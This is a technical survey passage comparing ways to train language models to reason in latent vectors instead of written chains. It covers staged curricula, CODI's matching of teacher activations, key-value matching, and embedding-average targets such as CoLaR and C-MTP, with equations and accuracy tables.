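When training kept the text but did not reset the optimiser between stages, accuracy reached only 24.7%. Skipping the reset lowered accuracy by more than half as much as removing the text did, even though the reset has nothing to do with what the thoughts should contain.

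The two groups that tested resetting the optimiser explain its benefit in nearly opposite ways. Deng and colleagues introduced it to prevent instability when the loss changes suddenly. Chen and colleagues think it helps by causing a disturbance, an "exploration shock". They saw gradients spike at each change of stage when they reset the optimiser, but much weaker gradients when they did not. They blame stale momentum, meaning that the old running averages keep the weights moving in directions that suited the previous stage. The arithmetic of AdamW partly fits their account. Just after a reset, the averages contain only the newest gradient, so the first update moves every weight by roughly the full learning rate, however small its gradient is. Neither group tested its explanation separately, for example by keeping the old averages and briefly raising the learning rate.

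*Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (Özeren and Assenmacher, 2025) also reports that Coconut's staged training is highly fragile. Özeren and Assenmacher applied it to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using chains written in ordinary sentences instead of bare equations. The model had already been trained to write those chains, and its scores on mathematics tests fell when latent states replaced the text.

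### Forgetting the earlier stages

In stage 1 of the pens problem, the model learns to take in $z_1$ and then write 36−5=31 and 31×2=62. A fully trained model should still be able to do this when given only one thought. But Cui and colleagues found that Coconut models given fewer thoughts than in the final stage of training tend to skip the remaining steps and write an answer immediately.

They suggest that later stages overwrite what the model learned in earlier ones. In the last stage, an answer always follows the marker that ends the latent states, so the model learns to answer whenever it sees the marker. This is a problem even when the model is only used with the full number of thoughts, because the curriculum's main contribution was to link each thought to the next written step, and the final loss doesn't preserve that link.

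They fix this by continuing to train on examples from earlier stages. At stage $k$, they draw examples from every stage $i$ up to $k$, in proportion to $i+1$. For example, during stage 3, 10% of the examples have the full written chain, 20% come from stage 1, 30% from stage 2 and 40% from stage 3. The model then wrote out the remaining steps correctly when it had fewer thoughts. Accuracy with all reasoning in latent states also rose, from 34.09% to 41.06% for GPT-2 on GSM8k-Aug, where a written chain scored 43.56%. On a version of the dataset with steps in ordinary sentences, accuracy with latent reasoning rose from 24.90% to 33.48%.

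If the 41.06% holds up, it is a large gain for a change in sampling. But a later table in the same paper gives the improved GPT-2 model's accuracy as 34.09%, the figure for the original, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. For Llama, the reported gain is much smaller, from 36.97% to 39.68%, while a written chain reaches 61.74%. The mixture also keeps training the model on written arithmetic, which may improve its answers without improving its latent states.

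Mixing alone didn't stop the model from bypassing its thoughts on ProsQA, where accuracy with noise in the latent input was still 94.8%. Cui and colleagues suspected that the final answer was part of the problem, because the loss includes it at every stage and so repeatedly trains the model to map questions to answers. They changed the early stages to score only the next written step. That change also failed on its own, but with both changes, adding the noise reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 4.4%. The model now depended on its latent input, though its accuracy without noise dropped by about four points. The 4.4% doesn't measure how much reasoning the states hold, because guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so the noise must have broken the model's output altogether.

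### Is a curriculum necessary?

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, claim to prove that it is. They treat training as imitation, in which a model sees samples of latent states and learns to produce similar ones. An ideal "expert" produces states that lead to the right answer, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the rate at which a model's states do so. Their first theorem concerns a model trained without a curriculum, on states from a biased source that succeeds less often than the expert. It says that

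$$\mathcal{R}(\hat\theta) \le \mathcal{R}(\theta^*) - C,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the trained model, $\theta^*$ is the expert and $C$ is a positive constant that more data can't remove.

The proof is an example with three possible states: one that leads to the right answer, a shortcut, and an irrelevant one. The training data contain only the shortcut, so the model learns to produce it every time, and its success rate falls toward zero.

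The proof shows that imitating bad states produces a bad model, but answer-only training scores the answer that follows from the states instead of imitating them. In this example the shortcut always leads to a wrong answer, so the answer-only loss would be high and would push the model away from the shortcut. Real shortcuts survive training because they often give the right answer. The proof also shows only that training can fail in one constructed case, not that it must fail whenever there is no curriculum.

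Their second theorem says that a model trained with a curriculum approaches the expert as the number of examples $n$ grows, with a gap of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $1-\delta$ is the probability that the bound holds. It assumes that the training examples include latent states drawn from the expert, that the model is log-linear (its log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, apart from a normalising term), and that the expected loss is strongly convex, which gives it a single minimum. A network like GPT-2 satisfies neither of the last two conditions. The first assumes away the original difficulty, since nobody has samples of correct latent states.

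Zou, Xiong and Liu argue that Coconut supplies the equivalent of such samples. They say the best thought summarizes the deleted steps and keeps everything needed to predict the rest. But Coconut's model never reads the deleted steps, and by the final stage there is no later reasoning left to predict. The guarantee would also apply to any other method that supplied expert states, with or without stages. The theorems therefore support a curriculum only if we assume that a curriculum is what produces good states.

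They cite Coconut without stages, which scored 52.4% on ProntoQA, close to guessing. But the answer-only model that Chen and colleagues trained scored 78.6% on the same test. Training directly on answers does badly in these experiments, but the drop to near chance seems to depend on the set-up.

The theoretical claim that a curriculum can be enough for some tasks is better founded. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* analyses problems such as parity, which asks whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Written chains can cut the number of examples needed to learn these tasks from exponential to polynomial in the size of the problem. The paper shows that gradually removing the chains during training keeps this reduction, but it doesn't rule out other ways of achieving it.

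CODI is a practical counterexample to the claim that training must proceed in stages. It trains all six latent states from the start, and in Cui and colleagues' tests it reached 43.59% on GSM8k with GPT-2, well above the original Coconut. It still relies on written reasoning during training, but only through its teacher, not through a written chain that is gradually shortened.

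## What does matching a teacher's activations pass on to the latent steps?

In CODI, the model goes through each training problem twice, once with the written chain and once with latent states instead. Training pulls one activation from the latent run toward its counterpart in the written run.

### Two tasks and three losses

For the pens problem, with three latent states instead of CODI's six, the two runs are:

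| Task | Sequence | What its own loss scores |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | question, 3×12=36, 36−5=31, "The answer is:", 62 | The chain and the answer |
| Student | question, $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$, "The answer is:", 62 | The answer |

The teacher task is ordinary training on written chains, except that the chain lacks its last step, 31×2=62. The student task has an answer-only loss. The third loss compares the two runs at the colon in "The answer is:", the last token before the answer:

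$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CODI}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_T + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_S + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big\lVert h^l_S - \mathrm{sg}[h^l_T]\big\rVert_1.$$

Here $T$ and $S$ mark the teacher and student runs, $h^l$ is the activation that layer $l$ produces at the colon, and $M$ is the number of layers. The bars stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between components. Activations differ a lot in size from layer to layer, so Shen and colleagues divide each layer's activations by the standard deviation of the teacher's activations at that layer in the current batch. They set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, and $\gamma$ to 1 for GPT-2 and 20 for Llama, where the match loss is much smaller.

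Both runs use the same weights, but the stop-gradient lets the gradient of the matching loss flow only through the student run. Without the stop-gradient, training could lower this loss by making the teacher run ignore its chain until its activations at the colon resembled the student's. Even with the stop-gradient, each update changes the weights that the teacher run will use next time, but the teacher loss keeps those weights good at writing chains.

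Matching the teacher's activations gives a much denser training signal than the answer does. For GPT-2 it compares 12 layers of 768 numbers, or 9,216, while the answer is usually only a token or two. The match also keeps training the model on problems it already gets right, where the answer loss has almost no gradient, because the gradient of the L1 distance stays the same size for each component until that component is very close to its target. This may be why CODI doesn't need to train in stages. Training GPT-2 for 40 passes through GSM8k-Aug took about 36 hours on one A100.

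### Why the token before the answer

Shen and colleagues chose the colon partly because Hadas Orgad and co-workers had found that the activation just before an answer encodes far more than the model's output probabilities do. They also give a mathematical argument about *attention*, the operation that lets one position take in information from earlier ones. In each layer, the colon produces a *query*, and every earlier position produces a *key* and a *value*. A softmax gives each value a weight, which is larger when its key fits the query better, and the weights add up to one. The colon then takes in the weighted sum of the values.

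The proof leaves out the softmax and a scaling factor. The sum then splits into a part from the question and the answer prompt and a part from the chain $R$:

$$a_{\text{chain}} \approx a_{\text{no chain}} + W_V R\,(W_K R)^{\top} q,$$

where $q$ is the colon's query and the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce keys and values. In this version the chain adds a separate term, which Shen and colleagues call a shift, and the student can learn to produce the same shift by reducing a simple distance.

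They write that the omission doesn't affect the core conclusion, but it does remove an interaction between the chain and the question. The weights add up to one, so any attention the colon pays to the chain comes off the question. If $\rho$ is the share of attention that goes to the chain, and $a_R$ is what the colon would take in from the chain alone, then keeping the softmax gives

$$a_{\text{chain}} = (1-\rho)\,a_{\text{no chain}} + \rho\,a_R .$$

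With $\rho = 0.9$, only a tenth of the question's contribution remains, so the change the chain makes also depends on the question. The proof also treats the colon's query and the tokens "The answer is" as identical with and without the chain. This holds only in the first layer, because those tokens come after the chain and absorb information from it. Finally, the proof applies a nonlinear function to the sum as though it acted on each part separately.

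None of this undermines the training method, because any two vectors differ by some shift and the L1 loss doesn't depend on where the shift comes from. The method only needs the teacher's activation at the colon to contain the information needed to answer, and the student to be able to reproduce that information. The ablations are better evidence on both points.

The teacher's activations at the colon don't always contain enough information about the answer. If the answer is negative, the model only has to predict the minus sign at that point, and the digits come later. Shen and colleagues found that removing problems with negative answers improved performance, and they suggest that the token after the colon may also hold important information.

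### Which parts do the work

These are the GPT-2 accuracies on GSM8k, in percent:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chain, no latent states | 19.1 |
| CODI without the match | 24.5 |
| Separate teacher, trained beforehand and then fixed | 27.1 |
| The same, but the student also learns to write chains | 42.2 |
| Separate teacher trained alongside a student that also learns to write chains | 42.7 |
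| CODI, but the teacher sees the last step | 31.7 |
| CODI in full | 43.7 |
| Written chain | 44.1 |

Matching the teacher's activations and practicing writing reasoning chains each help little alone. Accuracy is 24.5% with chain-writing alone and 27.1% with matching alone, but above 42% with both in all three versions where the teacher doesn't see the last step. Presumably the student needs to learn the arithmetic from written examples, and matching makes it use that arithmetic when it has latent states instead of text.

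Shen and colleagues give two reasons for using one model as both teacher and student. A fixed, fully trained teacher sets a target that an untrained student can't approach, whereas a teacher that learns alongside the student starts from the same point and makes the target harder gradually, which they call a warm-up effect. Sharing one model also matters because the same 768 numbers can represent different things in models with different weights.

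Both reasons are plausible, but the measured effects are small. Training the separate teacher alongside the student instead of beforehand adds 0.5 points, and merging the two models adds another 1.0. Each result comes from a single run, so gains this small could be noise. The largest change, 15 points, comes from teaching the student to write chains. Sharing a model helps mainly because the weights that produce the latent states then automatically learn from the written chains. It also avoids training and storing a second model.

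### The leak from the last step

Suppose that the teacher's chain for the pens problem did include 31×2=62. The teacher could then reach a low loss by copying "62" from a few tokens earlier, so its activation at the colon would need no trace of 31 or of the multiplication. The student's sequence has no "62" to copy, so matching that activation would only push the student's colon toward 62, as the answer loss already does. CODI's accuracy falls to 31.7% when the teacher's chains include the final step.

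When the chain stops at 36−5=31, the teacher has to do the last multiplication inside its layers at the colon. Its activations there must encode 31 and 2 before they can produce 62. The student's activations at the colon then need the same information, but the student has no text that contains 31.

If a problem has only one step, removing the last step leaves no chain. The teacher then has no more information than the student, so matching its activations can pass on nothing new.

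*KaVa* (Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues, 2025) tested the same leak on the one-billion-parameter Llama. It used a parallel version of CODI, in which the model computes 24 latent states together and refines them in three rounds instead of producing them one by one. Including the last step reduced accuracy from 53.4% to 47.2%, a smaller drop than in GPT-2.

### What the match leaves open

The match constrains the combined effect of all the latent states on one later activation, but sets no target for any single state. Attention adds up what each state contributes, so any combination of $z_1$ and $z_2$ that produces the same sum at the colon satisfies the match. The value 31 could come from $z_1$, from $z_2$, or partly from each.

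The match still constrains the student more than an answer-only loss does. An answer-only loss doesn't penalise the route through 72, but the match presumably would, because the teacher multiplies 31 by 2 at the colon and a student that subtracted 10 from 72 would have different activations there. The match has much less influence on earlier steps. The teacher no longer needs 36 at the colon, so 36 may leave little trace in the target.

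In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used CODI to train a small three-layer model on a task in which each step needs the result of the one before. In this task, $s_1 = x_1$ and each later value is $s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1$, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With two steps, the model has to find the intermediate value $s_2$ and combine it with the last input, $x_3$. Liang and Pan could read $s_2$ from all six latent positions, but $x_3$ went straight from the question to the position before the answer.

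They checked both routes by corrupting one input and then restoring the original activations at selected positions. When they corrupted $x_2$, restoring the marker that opens the latent states recovered every correct answer. Restoring the first latent state recovered about 80% of them and restoring the second about 70%, while restoring later ones had no effect. When they corrupted $x_3$, restoring any of the latent states had no effect.

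With three steps, the model formed both intermediate values. With four or more, Liang and Pan could reliably find only the last one or two. At the position where CODI applies its match, the teacher needs only the last intermediate value and the last input.

Liang and Pan offer another explanation, based on how much of the earlier history a model can discard and still solve the task. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of that history no longer matters. When they divided by a prime number instead, multiplying by anything other than zero erased nothing. Accuracy dropped, and the signs of step-by-step computation in the latent states largely vanished. The two explanations are compatible, since a target that doesn't require the early values doesn't train a model to keep them when the task can be solved without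 them.

Matching the teacher's activations also doesn't force the model to use its latent states on every problem. Cui and colleagues found that Llama trained with CODI still solved about 30% of GSM8k when they removed the latent states, roughly what a model without a chain of thought achieves.

### How close CODI gets to a written chain

On GSM8k, GPT-2 with six CODI thoughts scores within half a point of GPT-2 writing out its reasoning, which takes about 25 tokens on average. CODI scores slightly higher than the written chain on three other arithmetic tests: 42.9% against 41.8% on SVAMP (short word problems with small variations), 9.9% against 9.8% on GSM-Hard (GSM8k with larger numbers), and 92.8% against 90.7% on MultiArith (multi-step word problems).

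With the one-billion-parameter Llama, CODI scores 55.6% on GSM8k, compared with 61.6% for the written chain. CODI also trails the written chain on the other three tests, by about three to six points.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran CODI in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. On GPT-2, CODI scored 40.9% and written chains scored 42.5%. On Llama, CODI scored 53.9%, nine points below written chains at 63.0%. CODI's near-tie on GPT-2 therefore seems to be real, but it is partly because written chains help GPT-2 less than they help a larger model.

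### A teacher activation for every latent state

Other methods give each latent state its own teacher activation to match. But the teacher has one position for every written token and the student has far fewer, so the researcher must decide which parts of the chain each state should represent.

*Compressed Chain of Thought* (Cheng and Van Durme, 2024) uses a learned scorer to select a subset of the tokens in the teacher's chain, then trains each latent state to match the teacher's hidden state at one of them. The loss is a scaled squared difference, and the model is trained layer by layer. The number of latent states depends on the length of the chain, so a chain of 100 tokens gets ten states at tenfold compression.

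The scorer often picked punctuation and articles. This makes some sense, because the hidden state at a full stop already carries information about the sentence before it. But evenly spaced tokens worked about as well as the scorer's choices, so the scorer doesn't seem to have found where the reasoning happens.

The choice of which teacher tokens to match largely determines what a latent state holds. In the pens problem, the teacher predicts 31 from its hidden state at the equals sign in "36−5=". If $z_2$ is trained to match that state, it becomes a vector that leads to 31. If it is trained to match the state at the comma after 31, it becomes a vector from which the teacher would start writing the next step. Either way, the latent states follow the teacher's wording and order, and the student can't rearrange the calculation.

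On GSM8k, Cheng and Van Durme report 8.9% accuracy with no chain, 15.1% at twentyfold compression, 17.9% at tenfold compression and 31.5% with the full chain. Tenfold compression recovered about 40% of the full chain's benefit. Decoding was lossless from the teacher's true hidden states but not from the states the student generated, which suggests that the student's difficulty in imitating the teacher's states is an important source of the shortfall.

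### Matching keys and values

Kuzina and colleagues match keys and values instead of hidden states. Later tokens can get information from the chain only through its keys and values, which the model stores in a *key-value cache*. If a student's latent states produced the same cache as the teacher's chain, the answer tokens would have access to the same information.

They shorten the teacher's cache to the student's 24 positions by selection. Each layer has several attention heads, which each have their own keys and values. For every head in every layer, they score each position in the chain on two things: how much attention the answer tokens pay to it, and how different its key is from the other keys. The difference gets 90% of the weight in the score. They keep the 24 positions with the highest scores and add this loss to CODI's three:

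$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KV}} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\tilde k_i]-k_i\big\rVert + \big\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\tilde v_i]-v_i\big\rVert\Big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of latent states, $\tilde k_i$ and $\tilde v_i$ are the selected teacher keys and values across all layers and heads, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the student's. The bars stand for absolute or squared differences, depending on the model and dataset.

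Each head selects separately, so $z_2$ may have to match the key of "31" in one head and the key of an equals sign in another. No single token then corresponds to $z_2$, and matching whole hidden states would be impossible because no teacher position has that combination of keys.

On equation-only chains, however, there is little to select, because GSM8k-Aug chains average about 20 tokens and the student has 24 latent states. Kuzina and colleagues note that the selection usually keeps the whole cache. The latent states then copy the teacher's chain almost token by token, and they often reproduce its text when decoded. The method saves passes by computing the 24 states in three parallel rounds. The three-billion-parameter Llama needed an average of 6.4 passes per GSM8k problem, compared with 31.6 for a written chain.

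The method has more to compress when the chains are full sentences. Kuzina and colleagues report these GSM8k accuracies, in percent. The CODI figures for the one-billion-parameter Llama come from Shen and colleagues:

| Model | Training chains | No chain | CODI | KaVa | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Equations | 31.5 | 37.5 | 46.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Sentences | 31.5 | 20.2 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
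| Llama 3.2 1B | Equations | 30.9 | 55.6 | 56.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sentences | 33.1 | 49.7 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Equations | 41.7 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sentences | 41.7 | 55.9 | 60.0 | 68.4 |

KaVa scores higher than CODI in every row, and its score usually drops less when the chains change from equations to sentences. With Qwen and sentence chains, CODI does worse than a model with no chain. But the comparison slightly favours KaVa. For Qwen and the larger Llama, Kuzina and colleagues tuned only CODI's learning rate and took its other settings from the smaller Llama, while they tuned several more settings for their own method.

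The two targets can be compared more cleanly on the one-billion-parameter Llama, where Kuzina and colleagues also tested the model without each one. Accuracy on equation chains was 53.4% with only the match at the colon, in the parallel version, and between 52% and 53% with only the key-value match. With both, it was 56.5%. On short equation chains, matching the keys and values of every latent state therefore gave no higher accuracy than matching one activation before the answer, but combining the two worked better than using either alone.

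Matching every state also didn't remove the leak from the last step. Kuzina and colleagues argue that the key-value match compensates for the leak, but including the last step lowered their method's score by 5.3 points, compared with 6.2 points for the colon match alone. The 0.9-point difference is smaller than the standard error on the 6.2-point drop, which is 2.9.

### Looser ways to cover the whole chain

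*Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) objects in principle to position-by-position matching, arguing that it ties the student to how the teacher's text happens to divide up the reasoning. Its method is for agents, which take a series of actions such as calling a tool. It puts a block of latent states before each action and scores only the actions, so the blocks can hold whatever makes the next action more likely. Each action serves as an endpoint like CODI's, but without the activation match, so a problem has several endpoints.

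A teacher that also reasons in latent states can avoid the mismatch in length. *OPLD* (2026), which works on questions about images, gives the teacher and student eight latent steps each, gives the teacher extra information, and matches the two step by step. *OPLD* acknowledges that the teacher and student may still be at different stages of reasoning at the same step number. The approach also moves the original difficulty to the teacher, because someone has to decide how to train its latent states.

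Li and colleagues keep CODI's match at the colon and add a looser match to the whole chain. They learn a set of *prototypes* (reference vectors) and describe every latent state and chain token by how strongly it resembles each prototype. The Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure prevents the model from assigning everything to the same prototype. The loss trains a weighted mixture of the latent states to predict each chain token's description, and a weighted mixture of the chain tokens to predict each latent state's description.

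The first direction covers intermediate steps that the match at the colon leaves out. In the pens problem, that match requires only 31, but some combination of latent states must now also account for the tokens of 3×12=36. No state has a fixed token to copy. Early in training, the weights favour pairs at similar relative positions, so $z_1$ mostly matches the start of the chain. This preference fades to zero by the end of training.

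In Li and colleagues' tests, the addition raised CODI's GSM8k accuracy from 40.9% to 44.4% for GPT-2, from 53.9% to 56.6% for the one-billion-parameter Llama, and from 39.4% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The GPT-2 result is higher than the 42.5% they got with a written chain of thought, but the gap is smaller than the usual differences between papers.

The Qwen result is almost identical to KaVa's 46.9% on the same model, but the papers report different accuracies for the written chain. Li and colleagues report 59.8%, which is 13 points above their latent result, while Kuzina and colleagues report 50.6%, about four points above KaVa's.

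## What happens when each latent state is trained toward an average of word embeddings?

Matching a teacher's activations takes a second run through the model for every training problem. Using the embedding table takes less computation because it already holds a vector for each token of the written chain. A researcher can average the vectors of the tokens that a latent state replaces and train the state toward that average.

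### Making a label from written tokens

In the pens problem, $z_2$ replaces 36−5=31. If each number is one token, the step has five tokens and the target is

$$\bar e_2 = \tfrac{1}{5}\big[e(36)+e(-)+e(5)+e(=)+e(31)\big].$$

The average can cover a whole written step, as it does here, or a *span*, which is a fixed number of consecutive tokens regardless of where steps begin and end. With two-token spans, this step would need three vectors, one each for "36−", "5=", and "31" plus the next token.

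Using averages as the inputs at the latent positions can also restore the single training pass that Coconut and CODI give up. Every input is then known before training begins, so the model can process the question, the averages and the answer together. At test time there is no written chain to average, so the model has to produce each vector itself.

### What an average loses

An average ignores order:

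$$\frac{e(36)+e(-)+e(5)}{3}=\frac{e(5)+e(-)+e(36)}{3},$$

so 36−5 and 5−36 give the same vector. A language model normally keeps track of order because every token has its own position, but the averaged tokens all share one. The question often makes it clear that 5−36 is the wrong way round. It is less help with 36−5=31 and 36−31=5, which are both true and contain the same five tokens. Their averages are identical, although the next step should use 31 after the first and 5 after the second.

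Averaging loses less information over short spans. With two tokens per state, 36 and 5 end up in different vectors, and the order of the vectors shows which number came first. Averaging a pair like "5" and "=" also loses little, because the two tokens have only one sensible order.

An average seems to preserve which tokens went into it. In *Think Silently, Think Fast*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model called CoLaR on combined embeddings of this kind, then asked it for the price of 5 spoons when 7 cost 21 dollars. At two tokens per state, it produced seven states. For each state, they looked up the tokens whose embeddings pointed in the most similar direction, and together these tokens formed 21/7=3, 5×3=15. This is a single example that they chose, but the result is expected because two embeddings added together in a space of 2,048 dimensions can usually be told apart.

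Averaging also shrinks the vectors. If the components of different embeddings are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $c$ embeddings has variance $\sigma^2/c$, while dividing their sum by $\sqrt c$ instead of $c$ keeps the variance at $\sigma^2$. Tan and colleagues divide by $\sqrt c$, and their model's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 40.1% to 36.9% when they used a plain mean. Yerram and colleagues tried both and found no difference. The results probably differ because Tan and colleagues train one model on spans of every length from one to five, so a plain mean would give it vectors whose size depends on the span length, whereas Yerram and colleagues train a separate model for each length.

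### Why squared error lands between two targets

Training a latent state toward a target also requires a measure of the distance between them. The usual choice is squared error, which causes problems when the model can't tell which of several targets is coming.

Suppose that embeddings have only two components and that the next target is equally likely to be $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. The model has to output one vector $(u,v)$. Its expected squared error is

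$$\tfrac12\big[(u-1)^2+v^2\big]+\tfrac12\big[u^2+(v-1)^2\big]=\big(u-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(v-\tfrac12\big)^2+\tfrac12 .$$

The average squared error is smallest at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where it equals ½. If the model always predicts $(1,0)$, its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages to 1. The midpoint therefore has half the average error of either target, even though it is never correct.

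With absolute error, the sum of the absolute differences, the expected error is

$$\tfrac12\big(|u-1|+|u|\big)+\tfrac12\big(|v|+|v-1|\big).$$

For any $u$ between 0 and 1, $|u-1|+|u|$ equals 1, and the same goes for $v$. The expected error is therefore 1 everywhere in the square between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, including at both targets and the midpoint. Unlike squared error, absolute error gives the model no reason to move toward the midpoint, but it gives no reason to move away from it either. When the odds are uneven, absolute error is lowest at the more likely target. If $(1,0)$ has a 60% chance, the best prediction is $(0.6,0.4)$ under squared error and $(1,0)$ under absolute error.

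Minimizing squared error gives the mean of the possible targets, and minimizing absolute error gives the median of each component. Because the median is taken separately for each component, the resulting prediction can also be useless. For example, if the targets $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ are equally likely, each component is 0 with probability 2/3, so the prediction that minimizes absolute error is $(0,0,0)$.

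This uncertainty is common in arithmetic problems. In the problem about 600 employees, the chain could begin with the promotions or with the bonuses. If the model finds both equally likely, its best guess under squared error contains the embeddings of 180 and 60, each at half weight. A model that writes out its reasoning has the same uncertainty, but it picks one token and continues from it. The model with latent states can also be unsure of the arithmetic itself, because $\bar e_2$ contains the embedding of 31, and the model must finish the subtraction before it can produce a matching vector.

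Squared error also gives little weight to the token that matters most. If the model puts 30 into $z_2$ where the target has 31, the vector is off by a fifth of the difference between the two embeddings, so the squared error is a twenty-fifth of what it would be if the target were the number's embedding alone. In a written chain, the same mistake adds the full $-\log p(31)$ to the loss.

### Adding the target to staged training

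Chen and colleagues added a loss to their staged training of GPT-2 that penalised the squared distance between each latent state and the average word embedding of the corresponding reasoning step. The best accuracy on GSM8k fell from 31.2% to 23.2%. Accuracy was already lower at the first stage, when one latent state replaced one step (20.2% instead of 25.2%). Adding the same loss to answer-only training reduced accuracy from 18.3% to 13.1%.

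The target also made the deleted steps harder to recover, although it was meant to tie each state to its step. A small decoder trained on frozen states had a loss of 1.10 on states trained toward averages, 0.72 on states from staged training without that target, and 0.82 on states from answer-only training. This may be because the steps have a lot in common. Every step contains an equals sign and most contain one of four operators, so a vector close to the average of all steps already has a fairly low squared error but contains almost no information about any particular step.

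One reason Chen and colleagues blame the extra loss is that, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a small total distance doesn't guarantee that the state points in the right direction. They list only one weight for this loss, 1, which may have been too high, so some of the eight-point drop could come from the loss overwhelming the text signal.

They then tested how well a model could do if its states matched the targets perfectly. In this *oracle* experiment, they put the true averages, one per written step, between the question and the answer and trained GPT-2 to predict the answer. It peaked at 41.23%, against 43.1% for the model that writes its chain. Since even perfect targets did worse than text, they conclude that averaging a step severely damages the information in it.

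The comparison is odd because the model that scored 43.1% has to work out its own chain, while the averages come from the reference solution, including the last step. For the pens problem, the third vector is the mean of 31, ×, 2, = and 62, which contains the answer. A model that received the same chain as text could copy 62 and would score close to 100%. If GPT-2 also received true averages for the test problems, 41.23% is a very poor score, which suggests that GPT-2 could rarely pick the answer out of an average over a whole step. Chen and colleagues describe the true averages as an input during training but don't say what the model received at test time. If it was tested without the averages, the result is weak evidence about them.

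Even if one accepts the oracle's 41.23% as a ceiling, the trained model scored 18 points lower, at 23.2%. It did not produce the vectors it was supposed to match, which suggests that the loss or the optimisation contributed more to the failure than the missing word order.

### CoLaR: predicting a distribution over vectors

Tan and colleagues kept the combined embeddings and changed how the model predicts them. At each training step, CoLaR draws a span length $c$ between 1 and 5, cuts the chain into spans of that length and replaces each span with its combined embedding. The model reads the true vectors in one pass and is trained on two tasks at every latent position.

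The model's ordinary output layer is trained to predict one token drawn at random from the next span, so over many examples its probabilities come to cover all the tokens in the span. A second small network, the *latent head*, predicts the next combined embedding as a *Gaussian*, a bell-shaped distribution, by giving a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every component. At test time, the model draws a random vector from that distribution, uses it as the next input, and repeats until the output layer signals the end of the reasoning, so the number of states varies with the problem. Because the draws differ, the model can also try several routes for one question, which Tan and colleagues use later for training with rewards.

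The standard way to fit a Gaussian is to maximise the probability of the true vector $e$. For each component the loss is

$$\frac{(e-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma .$$

Tan and colleagues found that this version fitted simple maths problems poorly, so for those they used what they call a soft squared error, which averages the squared error over the random draws and rewards a larger spread. The average works out exactly, and apart from a constant the loss is

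$$(e-\mu)^2+\sigma^2-\alpha\log\sigma ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that they choose.

Neither version removes the midpoint problem. When a component is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best Gaussian has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of ½, so its most probable value still never occurs. A draw can land near 1 in both components or near 0 in both, which matches neither target. The soft squared error describes the uncertainty even less well. Its derivative with respect to $\sigma$ is zero when $\sigma^2=\alpha/2$, whatever the question. The spread is then a fixed amount of noise, and ordinary squared error trains the mean.

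Their ablations fit this reading. With two tokens per state on the one-billion-parameter Llama, they report these GSM8k accuracies, in percent:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CoLaR with the soft squared error | 40.1 |
| One predicted vector instead of a distribution | 39.7 |
| No token prediction within the chain | 39.1 |
| Plain mean instead of division by $\sqrt c$ | 36.9 |
| Standard Gaussian loss | 32.3 |
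| Written chain | 49.4 |

Replacing the distribution with a single vector lowered the score by 0.4 points. Using the standard Gaussian loss, which does let the spread depend on the question, lowered it by almost eight. The random draws may matter more on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the standard Gaussian version beat the single vector by about two points with the Llama model and tied with it on a Qwen model, using fewer latent states in both cases.

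CoLaR makes the model use its latent states. With noise in the latent input, the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 25.2% to 3.3%, a much larger proportional drop than Coconut's. Cui and colleagues class CoLaR as strong supervision because it aligns each state with particular tokens of the written chain, and they attribute the model's reliance on its states to this alignment.

### C-MTP: averaged inputs, predicted tokens

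Yerram and colleagues also build each latent state by averaging a span of token embeddings, but they never ask the model to predict the average. Their method, C-MTP, trains it to predict the tokens, using a technique called *multi-token prediction*. At each latent position, a small two-layer network turns the last hidden state into $s$ vectors, where $s$ is the span length, and the model's embedding table turns each vector into a probability for every token. The loss is the ordinary one for text, summed over the places $j$ in each span $i$:

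$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}=-\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{s}\log p_j\big(c_{i,j}\mid x, z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}\big).$$

Here $c_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of span $i$, and $p_j$ is the distribution for that position. Each position has its own target, so the loss depends on word order even though the averaged inputs don't.

At test time, the model samples one token for each place, averages their embeddings, and uses the average as the next input, continuing until one of the sampled tokens marks the end of the reasoning. These states aren't strictly continuous thoughts, because the model chooses tokens to form each one. Each state is a shortened piece of text that a researcher can read directly, and with two tokens per state, it can carry at most twice as many bits as a single written token.

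This method avoids the midpoint problem between tokens. If 31 and 30 are equally likely, the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of ½, and sampling then picks one of them. The next input is always an average of real embeddings, not a blend of two possible averages.

The training objective is close to the one the model learned from in pretraining, and Yerram and colleagues credit this for its speed: C-MTP needed about 5 passes through the data, and CoLaR about 50. On the one-billion-parameter Llama with GSM8k, they report these results:

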